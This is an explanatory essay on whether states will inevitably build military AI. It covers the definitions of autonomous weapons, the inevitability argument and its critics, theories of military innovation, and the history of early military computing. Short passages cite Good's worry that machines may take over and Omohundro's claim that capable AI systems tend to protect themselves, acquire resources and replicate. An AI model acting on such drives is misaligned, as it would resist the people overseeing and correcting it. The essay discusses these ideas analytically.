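# Military AI and the argument that states will inevitably build AI for warfare

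## What does the argument say, and what would "inevitable" mean?

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence to weapons. The term covers both a program that predicts when a truck will need a new gearbox and one that steers a missile in the last seconds of flight. Lawyers, officers, engineers and campaigners have argued since the early 2010s about how much of this the world should accept. A recurring reply is that the debate is pointless because states will build these systems anyway. On this view, armed forces adopt new technology early, as they did with computers, and no state can safely hold back while its rivals go ahead.

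Some people who argue that states will inevitably build AI for warfare want their own country to build it quickly. Others expect a catastrophe and see no way to prevent it. They do not all mean the same thing by "inevitable".

### The terms, and one drone strike

Most of the dispute concerns decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action, which a person then approves or rejects. NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, also includes software for planning operations and supply. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Turkish outlet Anews explained in November 2026 that the user may therefore not know which target the weapon will strike, or when or where. A drone that a pilot flies and fires by remote control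 is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced it is, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

Suppose a battalion sends a small armed drone against tanks along a tree line. With a human in the loop, the drone radios its camera picture back, and software draws a box round a shape and labels it a tank. The drone dives only after an operator looks at the picture, decides that the shape is a tank and not a tractor, and presses a key. The labelling software is a decision-support system, and the drone is not an autonomous weapon, because no attack happens without a person's approval.

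With a human on the loop, the software picks the tank and starts the attack by itself. The operator watches and has perhaps ten seconds to call it off before the drone strikes.

With a human out of the loop, the crew gives the drone a search area, a list of target types and a time limit, then launches it. The drone attacks the first shape that matches the list, and nobody sees its image of the target beforehand.

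The airframe, camera and warhead can be the same in all three cases, and the difference may be only a few lines of code. An enemy can also move an operator from on the loop to out of the loop for a particular attack by jamming the radio link she would use to stop it.

Terminal guidance falls between these cases. The operator chooses the tank while the link still works, and software steers the drone to it after the link has gone, when the operator can no longer change the decision. Governments have some freedom in how they classify such weapons. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, Mark Gubrud, a physicist who has long campaigned for a ban, objects that US policy (Directive 3000.09) classes the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile as only "semi-autonomous", although the missile searches a wide stretch of sea and uses its own computers to tell enemy ships from civilian ones.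 The policy defines target selection so that a person can select "a specific group of targets" and leave the rest to the machine.

### The steps of the argument

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Armed forces adopt useful technology early.
2. Computing shows it: military code-breakers were among the first users of electronic computers.
3. Rivalry punishes abstention. A state that goes without a useful weapon while its rival fields it risks defeat, or has to give way to threats.
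4. States cannot verify a ban on software, so none of them can count on the others to keep one.
5. Therefore states will build AI for warfare, whatever anyone prefers.

Some writers also conclude that the weapons may endanger the forces and states that own them. They argue that the competition that drives states to build such systems also rewards speed, and that commanders seeking speed are tempted to hand over more control than they can safely give up. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, argues that machines that react faster than people give an advantage in battle, but that giving up effective control over what happens in war could be catastrophic.

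The two historical premises matter less than their place at the top of the list suggests. In *20YY*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Work and Brimley (2014) argue that unmanned and autonomous systems will become central to war, but that the American defence industry is not leading the shift. Missiles, stealth and satellite positioning came largely out of government research, whereas the report says artificial intelligence, miniaturization and advanced computing come mostly from firms that sell to consumers and businesses. If they are right, armed forces are not early with this technology, but the conclusion may be even harder to reject, because a government that closed its own military laboratories would still face rivals who could buy most of the parts.

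Rivalry may stop any state from abstaining alone, though that depends on what each side expects of the other, which is a matter for game theory. Even if it does, states might still abstain together, and only premise 4, which says that bans must fail, rules that out. *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013), by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, quotes a newspaper line that correctly allows for this possibility: a robotic arms race "seems inevitable unless nations collectively decide to avoid one". A reader who accepts the premises about history and rivalry but doubts that bans must fail therefore has no reason to accept the conclusion.

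That premise also mixes two difficulties. Compliance is hard to check, because an inspector who opens up the battalion's drone will find the same hardware whether or not a person has to approve each attack. It is also hard to agree on what to check, which is the difficulty the law professor Matthew Waxman emphasizes. Waxman (2014), in *CNAS Report on War in the Robotic Age*, argues that human involvement lies on a sliding scale and varies with the mission, so states will find it extremely hard to settle where a prohibition begins, and a ban "will not be an easily policed bright-line rule". Better inspection would help only with the first difficulty.

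The phrase "AI for warfare" in the conclusion covers both decision-support systems and autonomous weapons, and the conclusion is much easier to defend for decision-support systems. In *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), Robert Work, who co-wrote *20YY* and later became US deputy defense secretary, told Axios about a Pentagon war game in which less experienced officers with AI beat veteran officers without it. This is weak evidence, because it is one game described by a man who had spent years promoting the technology. Even taken at face value, the result gives an army a reason to buy software for its officers, but no reason to remove them.

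### Who has argued it, and in what words

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual task. He later changed his mind, according to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. In 1998, Good wrote a third-person biography of himself for the IEEE Computer Society, which was giving him an award. Good's former assistant gave Barrat a copy after Good died. In it, Good suspects that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction". He thinks international competition means that "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he calls us lemmings.

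Good's remark, which people sometimes cite in the debate about weapons, is only partly relevant to it. He was writing about superintelligent machines in general, in a playful text, and he gave no argument. But he describes the same mechanism as the later writers, in which each country goes on because the others do.

Omohundro supplied more of the reasoning in *Autonomous systems are imminent*. He argues that a person in the loop limits a system to human reaction times, and that the faster side in a contest can win outright. Stock traders feel this pressure too, but he thinks it is strongest in military conflict, and his example is Israel's Iron Dome, which has to intercept a rocket before it lands. He adds that autonomous systems are much cheaper to replicate than systems that need many human operators. He expected these pressures and the falling cost of computing to lead to the deployment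 of very powerful autonomous systems "within the next decade or so".

He also drew the further conclusion, but his argument for it does not depend on haste. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013) he argues that designers will want systems that act approximately rationally, and that rational systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and replicate, because these help with almost any goal. He expects such systems to do harm unless people design them very carefully. This claim is about capable agents of any kind, and it requires a system much more capable than a faster missile defence.

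The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman gave the argument its best-known legal form. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), they wrote that lethal autonomous machines "will inevitably enter the future battlefield", though one small step at a time. They attribute this to both supply, since better sensors and computers make smarter machines possible, and demand, since military operations keep getting faster.

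Work's position is the one that readers most often oversimplify. He and Brimley wrote of "this inevitable transition" to unmanned and increasingly autonomous systems, a broad category, and they expected it because of operational necessity and the rising cost of personnel and crewed vehicles. The second reason would apply even to a country with no rivals. Work was much more guarded about weapons that kill without a person's decision. "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine", he said in 2016, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, with an exception for things faster than human reaction, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He worried that authoritarian governments might choose otherwise. In 2019 he told a conference that the unsupervised, self-targeting weapon that campaigners wanted to ban "doesn't exist", might not be feasible, and would not be used by any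 western army, as Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots 'Unethical' & 'Immoral'* (2019) reported. Gubrud, however, quotes him as saying that the United States may need to "delegate authority to machines" because people cannot operate at the same speed. That is consistent with his refusal to delegate lethal authority if the refusal depends on what rivals do, but in that case the refusal is weak.

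Mike Martin, a former British army officer, gave the bluntest version of the argument. After more than 3,000 people and 236 organisations, including Elon Musk and the founders of Google DeepMind, pledged not to develop lethal autonomous weapons, Martin (2018) wrote in UnHerd that the pledge was pointless because others "will continue to do so". He still wanted a global arms control agreement on military AI. He read history as showing that states reach such agreements once every side has too much to lose, and concluded that the quickest way to get one would be for the United States and its allies to build world-class systems first.

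### Three claims under one word

"Inevitable" can stand for at least three claims here. They differ in what would prove them.

**Some state will build such weapons.** One case is enough to establish this. Scharre and Brimley made a claim of this type in War on the Rocks in 2014, writing that the robotics revolution would happen "whether the U.S. moves first in this arena or not". The claim was already true of defensive weapons by then. Anderson and Waxman cite the Patriot and Phalanx anti-missile systems and Iron Dome in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

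**Every major power will build them.** This claim needs evidence about each power, and a lasting refusal by any one of them would refute it. It may also be true of some types of system and not others, since a government can buy decision-support software and still require a person to approve each attack.

**No limit on any kind of military AI can hold.** This is the strongest of the three claims because it covers every kind of weapon and every kind of limit, including a ban on weapons that hunt people, a cap on numbers, and a rule that keeps software out of decisions to launch nuclear missiles. One durable limit would disprove it. It also doesn't follow from the other two claims, since all the major powers could own autonomous weapons and still keep to an agreement about which targets those weapons may attack.

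People often treat evidence for the weakest claim as evidence for the strongest. Iron Dome, for example, is a highly automated weapon that works under time pressure people cannot match. No government is likely to give it up, and other states will want something like it. This does not show that a ban on autonomous weapons is hopeless, because Iron Dome shoots at rockets, and its existence has no bearing on whether states could agree not to field drones that search a town for men of military age.

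Lawfare's *A Policy Paper on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which presents Anderson and Waxman's position, says in one sentence that the incremental development and deployment of these weapons "is inevitable, and any attempt at a global ban will be ineffective". These two claims need separate support. Anderson and Waxman offer some for the second by pointing to the difficulty of drawing the line and the commercial origin of the technology. They also write that a ban would fail to stop the states whose possession of such weapons would be most dangerous, which is a narrower claim than that no limit can hold. It could be true of a rule that most states obey, and the rule might still be worth having if it kept the weapons rare. The rule would be worth much less if one state's cheating led all the others to follow, and the real disagreement seems to be about whether it would.

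Neither Work nor Martin holds the strongest claim. Martin wants a treaty eventually. Work attacked the campaigners, but in the same speech he said that the United States needed to cooperate with Russia and China so that none of them creates a "destabilizing" AI system. AI in the command of nuclear forces alarmed him most.

Opponents of the argument also reject different parts of it. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, called his 2012 paper "The evitability of autonomous robot warfare", using "evitability" to mean avoidability. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued against fully autonomous weapons under the laws of war. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the treaty was "inevitable" instead. In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls for a global ban, although he grants that his main objection does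 not apply to undersea weapons or air superiority fighters. Mary Ellen O'Connell, writing as an international lawyer, opposes the arms-first view of security in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*. Gubrud has wanted a ban on machine decisions to kill since the late 1980s. Scharre wrote in 2014 that the revolution would come regardless, but his *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) disputes that the military competition in AI is an arms race.

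## Do armed forces really adopt new technology first?

Armed forces have adopted some useful technologies early and others late, and modern AI has more in common with the late cases. This weakens the argument's first premise, that armed forces adopt useful technology early. Popular histories of invention seem to support the premise. Air forces flew jets before airlines did, navies used radar before merchant ships had it, satellite navigation began as a military system, and the atomic bomb never had civilian buyers. But scholars who study military organisations also describe armies that neglect promising weapons for years and adopt them after a defeat or under orders.

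### Why an army might buy first

New devices usually start out expensive and unreliable. A factory owner will usually wait to buy one because it won't save enough money to justify the price. A general may buy it sooner because going without it could mean losing. If a night sight costs as much as a car and breaks every month, hunters won't buy it, but an army that expects to fight in the dark may order thousands and send mechanics along with them. Those orders keep the maker in business while it improves the product and brings the price down.

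Armed forces can also suffer severe losses very quickly. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation* give two examples. Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force in a day in 1967, and Japan lost four aircraft carriers in a day at Midway. Large companies generally take years to ruin each other. Great powers therefore give their armed forces a great deal of money, some of which pays for research that no company would fund. Secrecy also helps justify more spending at the start, because an enemy cannot copy a weapon it cannot see, so the advantage lasts longer.

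The same pressures can also make armed forces slow to adopt new technology. An officer whose mistake could lose a war has good reason to distrust anything new, and just before a battle a poor but familiar doctrine may be safer than a better one that nobody has practised. Secrecy keeps out critics at home as well as spies. According to the MIT notes, Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, worked hard to keep its war plan from politicians and even from Pentagon officials.

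Most armed forces also spend years without any reliable test of their equipment or tactics, and exercises can only partly make up for this. A shopkeeper, by contrast, learns within months whether a new till works. So even an army willing to pay almost anything for a better weapon may have no good way to tell which one is better.

### Why armies often come late

The American political scientist Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a comparison of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars, that armed forces rarely make large changes when left alone. In his account, they change after a defeat, or when civilian leaders who fear one intervene. The civilians lack the technical knowledge to make the changes themselves, so they rely on unconventional officers, whom Posen calls mavericks. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, describes this relationship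 between powerful outsiders and creative insiders as the core of Posen's theory.

Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) traces military innovation to competition inside the services. In a navy, for example, submariners, pilots and gunners compete for money and promotion. Rosen argues that a major innovation succeeds when one group develops a new idea of how to win wars and prevails over the others. The group needs senior officers who will protect it and a career path, since ambitious lieutenants will avoid a specialty that never produces admirals. Innovation is therefore slow, because those lieutenants need years to rise to command. *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which questions Rosen's thesis, summarises him as saying that major innovation happens mainly in peacetime and often takes decades, while war favours smaller adaptations.

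StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2012) claims that senior American aviation officers resisted armed drones until after the attacks of September 2001 because they were pilots and did not want to put pilots out of work. It is an opinion piece and cites no documents. But *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, also describes the US Air Force as dominated by fighter pilots and relatively hesitant to invest in uncrewed aircraft. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance for the US military's failure to fund production of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it autonomously.

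The pilots' motives fit Rosen's theory. The timing, if StrategyPage has it right, fits Posen's better, because an attack and a war overcame the resistance. *Military Adaptation in War*, from IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, argues more generally that most armed forces impose their prewar ideas on the war they are fighting and adapt only after great losses.

Scholars of military innovation have largely abandoned the idea that fear of a rival's weapons is enough to make a force innovate. They think fear makes change possible, but they look elsewhere for its cause. This weakens the inevitability argument, which relies heavily on rivalry, but only to a limited extent. These scholars define innovation as a change in how a force fights, and a frightened government can buy a new weapon without making such a change.

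### Money and organisation

The theory that applies most directly to AI comes from Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. It says a state needs two things to adopt a major military innovation after someone else has demonstrated it. The first is money, and the amount needed depends mostly on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian buyers share the expense. The second is organisational capital, meaning a force's ability to change its recruitment, training and methods. A state can succeed only if it has enough of both, because a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of the other.

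Horowitz uses three indicators of organisational capital, which can't be counted the way dollars can. A force scores well if it defines its job broadly, spends a lot on experiments, and is "young", meaning that little time has passed since a change of regime or defeat in a major war. He then places four innovations on the two scales.

| Innovation | Money required | Organisational change required |
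|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low |
| Battleships | Medium | Medium |
| Suicide terrorism | Low | High |

The atomic bomb best supports the claim that armed forces adopt new technology first. A government paid for it, there was no consumer demand for it, and an air force that already flew heavy bombers had to change less to drop it than navies did to use aircraft carriers.

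The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and came out of the First World War far ahead. By 1939 its carriers and their aircraft were obsolete, and Japan and the United States had overtaken it. Money was part of the reason, as Britain also had to pay for defence against bombers from the continent. The Japanese historian Katsuya Tsukamoto, in *Naval Air Operation*, considers organisation more important. In 1918 Britain created an independent air force, which absorbed the navy's squadrons and pilots. From 1924 the two services shared control of naval flying, with the air force in charge of designing and producing the aircraft, and the navy lost interest in flying.

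Rear Admiral William Moffett, who led the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, successfully lobbied politicians to let the navy keep its aircraft. After a board of inquiry in 1925, the navy reserved command of its carriers and air stations for pilots, so a young officer could fly and still hope to become a captain. Some promising senior officers took a course as airborne observers so that they could transfer into aviation. Japan's navy also kept its aircraft, and in 1928 it grouped its carriers with destroyers in a permanent division that could train alongside the battleships.

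This evidence fits Horowitz's theory, strongly supports Rosen's, and fits Posen's less well. In Japan, serving officers held the post of navy minister and civilians had little influence over naval policy, yet the navy still innovated. In Britain, the reform that damaged the carriers was itself an enthusiastic adoption of a new technology, the aeroplane.

However, organisation can be too convenient an explanation. Horowitz attributes the British failure to the navy's attachment to the battleship, which led admirals to see aircraft as spotters for the big guns. Tsukamoto attributes it to the split with the air force. Tsukamoto's explanation seems better, because American and Japanese admirals were also attached to battleships, so that attachment alone cannot explain why they succeeded and the British failed.

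*Book Review*, in the Yale Review of International Studies, argues that Horowitz never defines organisational capacity precisely in his book, so a reader can end up inferring that a state had it from the fact that the state succeeded. Critics writing for H-Diplo, a scholarly forum on international history, doubt that an organisation's age measures its flexibility and propose using size instead, at least for the terrorist groups among his cases.

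The same reviewer complains that Horowitz neglects demand. North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the poorest economies in the world because it badly wanted them. His account of aircraft carriers has a similar gap. The United States and Britain both had dangerous rivals, but the United States needed carriers to fight Japan across an ocean where it had few island bases, whereas Britain had to plan for Germany and Italy too. The Washington naval treaty of the early 1920s also let the Americans and Japanese convert large warships into carriers, while Britain, which had built carriers first, had to make do for years with the outdated ones it already had.

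Still, the two requirements are useful as long as one applies them to a particular use before looking at the outcome. They held up again in later attempts at carrier warfare. Horowitz notes that the Soviet Union tried for decades to master it and failed, and that China, after two decades of work, was only just becoming competent in 2018.

### The same two requirements for AI

Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine rather than to any weapon, because it is a component of many things. Its cost therefore varies. Training an advanced model takes a lot of computing hardware, which favours rich countries and companies. Running a finished model takes much less, and copying it takes almost nothing. If military uses stay close to commercial ones, he expects them to spread quickly and the first user's lead to be short. If the most useful systems come from specialised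 defence research, or training costs exclude most countries, the leaders will keep their advantage longer.

The organisational requirement varies even more. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with image-recognition software, did not threaten any influential group. Analysts had too much footage, the software sorted it, and pilots' jobs stayed the same. Horowitz therefore counts it as easy to adopt. Large swarms of cheap drones are hard to adopt, because an air force that fought with them would need different recruits and promotion rules, and might need far fewer of the crewed aircraft on which its senior officers built their careers.

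Software that lets a remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper fly and attack by itself might be a small technical change, but it could be an enormous organisational one. An established air force might therefore buy decision-support software years before it buys autonomous weapons, even if both became available at the same time and cost the same. This is an inference from the theory, and it might not hold in a war.

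A country with a small population and trouble finding recruits would have a stronger reason to adopt military AI quickly. Horowitz mentions Australia, Canada and many European states as countries where replacing soldiers with machines is attractive. Some newcomers also have no expensive aircraft to protect. The state with the most advanced laboratories may not be the one that adopts AI most thoroughly, just as the navy that invented the aircraft carrier was not the one that made the most of it.

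### What the list of inventions leaves out

The usual list of military firsts is misleading, even if every entry is accurate, because it leaves out the technologies that others used first. Suppose armed forces were first to use 20 of the technologies that later proved useful in war. The same list of 20 would mean they were first 80 percent of the time if there were 25 useful technologies in all, but only 10 percent of the time if there were 200. Testing the premise would require compiling the useful technologies without regard to where they came from, then checking who used each one first. It would also require including the military projects that led nowhere, which popular histories tend to leave out.

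Another distortion comes from grouping technologies that armed forces commissioned with those they adopted from elsewhere. The Pentagon was early with GPS because it had GPS built. This is good evidence of what military money can create, but little evidence of how quickly officers adopt something a civilian company already sells.

Railways are a better comparison for that. Horowitz points out that companies built dense networks because shipping goods by rail was profitable, and that every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-19th century. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together to move and concentrate troops. Its rivals had the same equipment but had to reorganise to catch up, because Prussia's lead was in planning.

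The history of the machine gun and the tank weakens the premise in a similar way, although armies did not simply reject either weapon. Acquiring machine guns was much easier than working out how to fight when both sides had them. Horowitz writes that a machine gun helped an attacker whose opponent had none, but once both sides had machine guns and barbed wire, the combination helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War.

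Britain was the first to send tanks into battle, in 1916. But it was Germany that combined them with other arms well enough to defeat the best of the French army in about six weeks in 1940, even though France had plenty of tanks. Paul Scharre, the CNAS analyst, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that cavalry officers had not been very enthusiastic about tanks. He also said that in most such changes, finding the best way to use a technology matters more than getting it first.

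Soldiers can also adopt a technology before their headquarters does. In the Spanish Civil War, German crews fired 88-millimetre anti-aircraft guns at tanks with great success, yet a German army review in 1937 dismissed the gun for that purpose. So whether the army adopted the weapon early or late depends on whether one considers the crews or the institution. Griffin describes research on the British army in Afghanistan which suggests that clever improvisation by small units may even reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. A battalion's finding a good use for a commercial chatbot is therefore poor evidence that its army has changed.

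### Where modern AI came from

Specialists call the movement of technology from military to civilian use "spin-off" and the reverse "spin-on". The standard examples of spin-off come from early digital computing, with machines such as ENIAC. The AI that armed forces now want has mostly come from civilian use.

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, had its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, when a University of Toronto team won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Companies applied the method to photographs, speech and advertising, and in 2015 Google released its TensorFlow software for anyone to use. The Pentagon started Project Maven, with Google as a partner, in April 2017, five years after the Toronto result. The project's underlying task was to find and label objects in pictures, which consumer photo software already did.

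Large language models followed the same route. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind them, in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2023, nine months later, the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to study what generative AI could do for it. That was quick for a government, and shorter than the wait for Maven, but the task force's job was to study a technology that office workers all over the world had already been using for most of a year.

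Defense officials had little choice but to look to commercial firms for AI. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Andrew Bowne (2023) writes that commercial industry predominantly funds AI and develops it for civilian uses, and that the Pentagon lags far behind the commercial sector in using it. He surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms, who generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract rules, which he considers among the most significant obstacles. Setting fixed requirements in advance makes it hard to buy software that its makers keep changing. Contracting can therefore slow adoption even when a military is willing, as the standard account assumes, to pay for performance and tolerate early faults.

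American defence agencies paid for university AI research for decades before 2012, and some robotics companies, such as Boston Dynamics, also received military funding. This is consistent with the claim that armed forces fund important technology early, although companies paid for most of the later work that produced usable deep learning systems and language models. The claim that armed forces are also the first to use new technology is true of nuclear weapons but not of modern image recognition or chatbots.

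The claim that whole forces adopt new technology early, meaning that they reorganise around it, has the least historical support. Britain did not reorganise early around aircraft carriers, and the US Air Force appears not to have done so around drones. In 2018 Horowitz found no application of AI that amounted to a military innovation in this sense. Scharre said in 2025 that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget. Budget shares understate the role of software, which can be cheap to buy when private investors have already paid to develop it, but a figure this low hardly suggests that the US military has reorganised around AI.

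The Royal Navy was late to build modern carriers, but it did build them. The American generals who disliked armed drones ended up with fleets of them. In these cases, resistance inside the armed forces delayed adoption but didn't prevent it, and Scharre expects battlefield performance to decide the matter eventually. Delay could still be valuable, since it gives governments time to agree on limits before a weapon has its own budget, career path and senior officers with a stake in keeping it.

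## What does the history of early military computing show?

Early computing is the best example for the claim that armed forces take up new technology first. British code-breakers and the US Army paid for two of the first electronic computers, the US Air Force paid for a computer network to defend North America, and the American government bought nearly all of the first microchips. This money made computers arrive sooner and changed how engineers designed them. There is much less evidence that the weapons that used them were inevitable.

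### Code-breaking, gun tables and the hydrogen bomb

Bletchley Park, Britain's code-breaking centre, began using Colossus in early 1944 against the cipher that the German high command used for teleprinter messages. Its designer, Tommy Flowers, was a Post Office engineer who had used vacuum tubes in telephone equipment. Tubes had a reputation for burning out, and people at Bletchley doubted that a machine with some 1,600 of them could run for long, so Flowers began building it with his own laboratory's backing. Once the code-breakers saw it work they wanted more, and they had ten by the end of the war. The government then dismantled most of them and kept the project secret until the 1970s, so manufacturers could not copy the design. A few people who had worked at Bletchley did go on to build computers elsewhere.

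ENIAC had far more influence. The US Army ordered it from the University of Pennsylvania in 1943 to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim for a given range, shell and wind. It cost about $487,000, weighed 30 tons and contained about 18,000 vacuum tubes, and the war ended before anyone could use it. Its first job, on 10 December 1945, came from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The program is still classified, but the American Physical Society's *December 1945* says it probably dealt with how to ignite a hydrogen bomb. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history that argues for public spending on computing research, presents the link to the hydrogen bomb as fact.

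OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, credits the mathematician John von Neumann with recognizing that ENIAC, a computer designed for artillery calculations, could also work on the problems of Los Alamos. ENIAC's builders had made it programmable, so the same hardware could do calculations for gunners or bomb designers.

### An air-defence network and the memory it needed

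In 1944 the US Navy wanted a flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft, so that it would not have to buy a new simulator for every design. Jay Forrester, who led the computer side of the project at MIT, concluded that the analog computers in ordinary simulators would be too slow. After hearing about ENIAC, he chose a digital design in early 1946. The project soon shifted from the simulator to a larger goal, a general-purpose computer called Whirlwind that would respond to events as they happened.

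Forrester had planned to spend $875,000. His estimate for the computer alone was $1.9 million by March 1946 and almost $3 million by 1947. By 1949 Whirlwind was using nearly 65 percent of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics research budget. The Office planned to cut Whirlwind's annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000.

The Air Force rescued the Whirlwind computer. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired an Air Force committee on air defence, realised that Whirlwind might be able to track incoming bombers. MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to develop an air defence system, which became SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Radars on land, on ships and in aircraft sent their readings to a direction centre. A computer there combined the readings and displayed the result on screens, which operators used to follow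 and identify aircraft.

Whirlwind needed a better memory for this. Some early computers stored numbers as pulses of sound in a tube of mercury, and had to wait for the right pulse to arrive. Forrester tried storing numbers as electric charges in special tubes, which were faster but expensive and unreliable. He then turned to magnetic cores, small rings of magnetic material on a grid of wires. A ring magnetised in one direction stands for 0 and in the other for 1, and the computer can reach any ring directly by selecting the two wires that cross there. His team demonstrated a prototype in late 1951. By 1953 cores had replaced Whirlwind's entire memory, and the computer could reach any item in nine microseconds.

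Most commercial customers had little reason to pay for fast, highly reliable computers. An office that ran its payroll overnight could put up with slow memory and repeat the job if a tube failed, but an air-defence centre that lost its radar picture for ten minutes might miss a raid. The Air Force paid for speed and reliability, and it put two computers in each centre so that one could take over if the other failed. Once core memory existed, however, commercial customers wanted it too. It displaced other types within about five years and remained the main form of computer memory until 1973. MIT earned $25 million in royalties on sales outside government, more than the $17.4 million that the Navy and Air Force together had spent on Whirlwind.

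IBM benefited even more. The National Research Council reports that it built 56 computers for SAGE and earned over $500 million from them, with 7,000 to 8,000 employees on the project at its peak. Air Force contracts brought in more than half of IBM's revenue from electronic data processing in the 1950s, according to Noble, in *IBM Research Center*. Their share of IBM's total revenue was smaller because the company still had a large business in punched-card machines. The Air Force paid for IBM to learn how to build large electronic computers, and IBM used what it had learned from SAGE in SABRE, the airline reservation system it marketed in 1964. The organisation that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, of whom 6,000 had left for other employers.

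SAGE was less impressive as a defence. The Air Force opened the first direction centre in 1958 and the last of 23 in 1963, at an estimated total cost of $8 billion to $12 billion. By then the main threat came from ballistic missiles, which SAGE could not stop.

### Who bought the first microchips

Companies invented the microchip, or integrated circuit, which puts several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments made one in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild devised a version that was easier to manufacture the following year. The armed services had been backing other ways to shrink electronics, but they soon became the best customers for this one. A few kilograms matter much more in a missile than in an office, and JEDEC, the industry's standards body, explains that military and aerospace buyers could justify the high price because chips were small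 and light and used little power.

FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes the policy analyst Anna Slomovic, who credits two purchases with moving chips into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer, and soon after, the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile's guidance system. The figures below, based on a table from the website History of Computer Communications, show what followed.

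| Year | US chip shipments to federal agencies ($ million) | US chip shipments to all other customers ($ million) | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Writers sometimes quote these percentages as the military's share, but they include NASA, so the military's share was smaller, though it is unclear by how much. FedTech repeats a claim from a television documentary that NASA was buying 60 percent of American chips by the mid-1960s. That seems too high. The Computer History Museum's *1962* says the Apollo computer used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total, while federal agencies spent $111 million on chips from 1962 to 1965. For the claim to be true, NASA would have had to buy many more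 chips for other equipment. The museum also says Minuteman II had overtaken Apollo as the largest single buyer by 1965.

As manufacturers filled the early orders, they learned to spoil fewer chips, so each good one cost less. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that many components had cost more than $100 when the government was the only customer, but that industrial buyers could now get a flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single bit, for a dollar. The prices are for different products, so the real fall was probably smaller, but prices clearly fell. By 1967 private customers were buying more than half of all chips, even though the government was spending more than ever.

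The military's lead did not last. In the 1980s the Pentagon spent more than $900 million on a programme to bring commercial chip technology into military electronics. Few of the new chips reached military systems, because weapons took so long to buy that their electronics were always out of date.

### ARPA and the promise of thinking machines

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the founding workshop of AI research, held at Dartmouth College in 1956, and Bell Laboratories and IBM also helped. By about 1960 IBM had lost interest. The Air Force was already funding Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, whose Logic Theorist program could prove theorems. In 1962 ARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, opened a computing office. From then until the 1990s, ARPA provided most US funding for AI research, according to the National Research Council.

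J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who first ran the office, justified AI to the military as a way to improve command and control. He himself wanted to make computers into partners for human thought. For a decade or more, the researchers he and his successors funded at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie could largely ignore immediate applications. In 1969 Congress barred the military from funding research without a direct military purpose, and the agency, which became DARPA in 1972, began to ask for results it could use.

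DARPA launched its ambitious Strategic Computing programme in 1983. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that the agency spent an extra $1 billion over the next decade trying to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think. War on the Rocks describes the plan as a pyramid of technologies, with chips and computer designs at the bottom and progress at each level feeding the one above. At the top were the applications DARPA promised to the armed services. These were a vehicle that could find its own way across hostile country for the Army, a Pilot's Associate that would respond to a fighter pilot's spoken commands for the Air Force, and a set of programs to help commanders manage a battle for the Navy.

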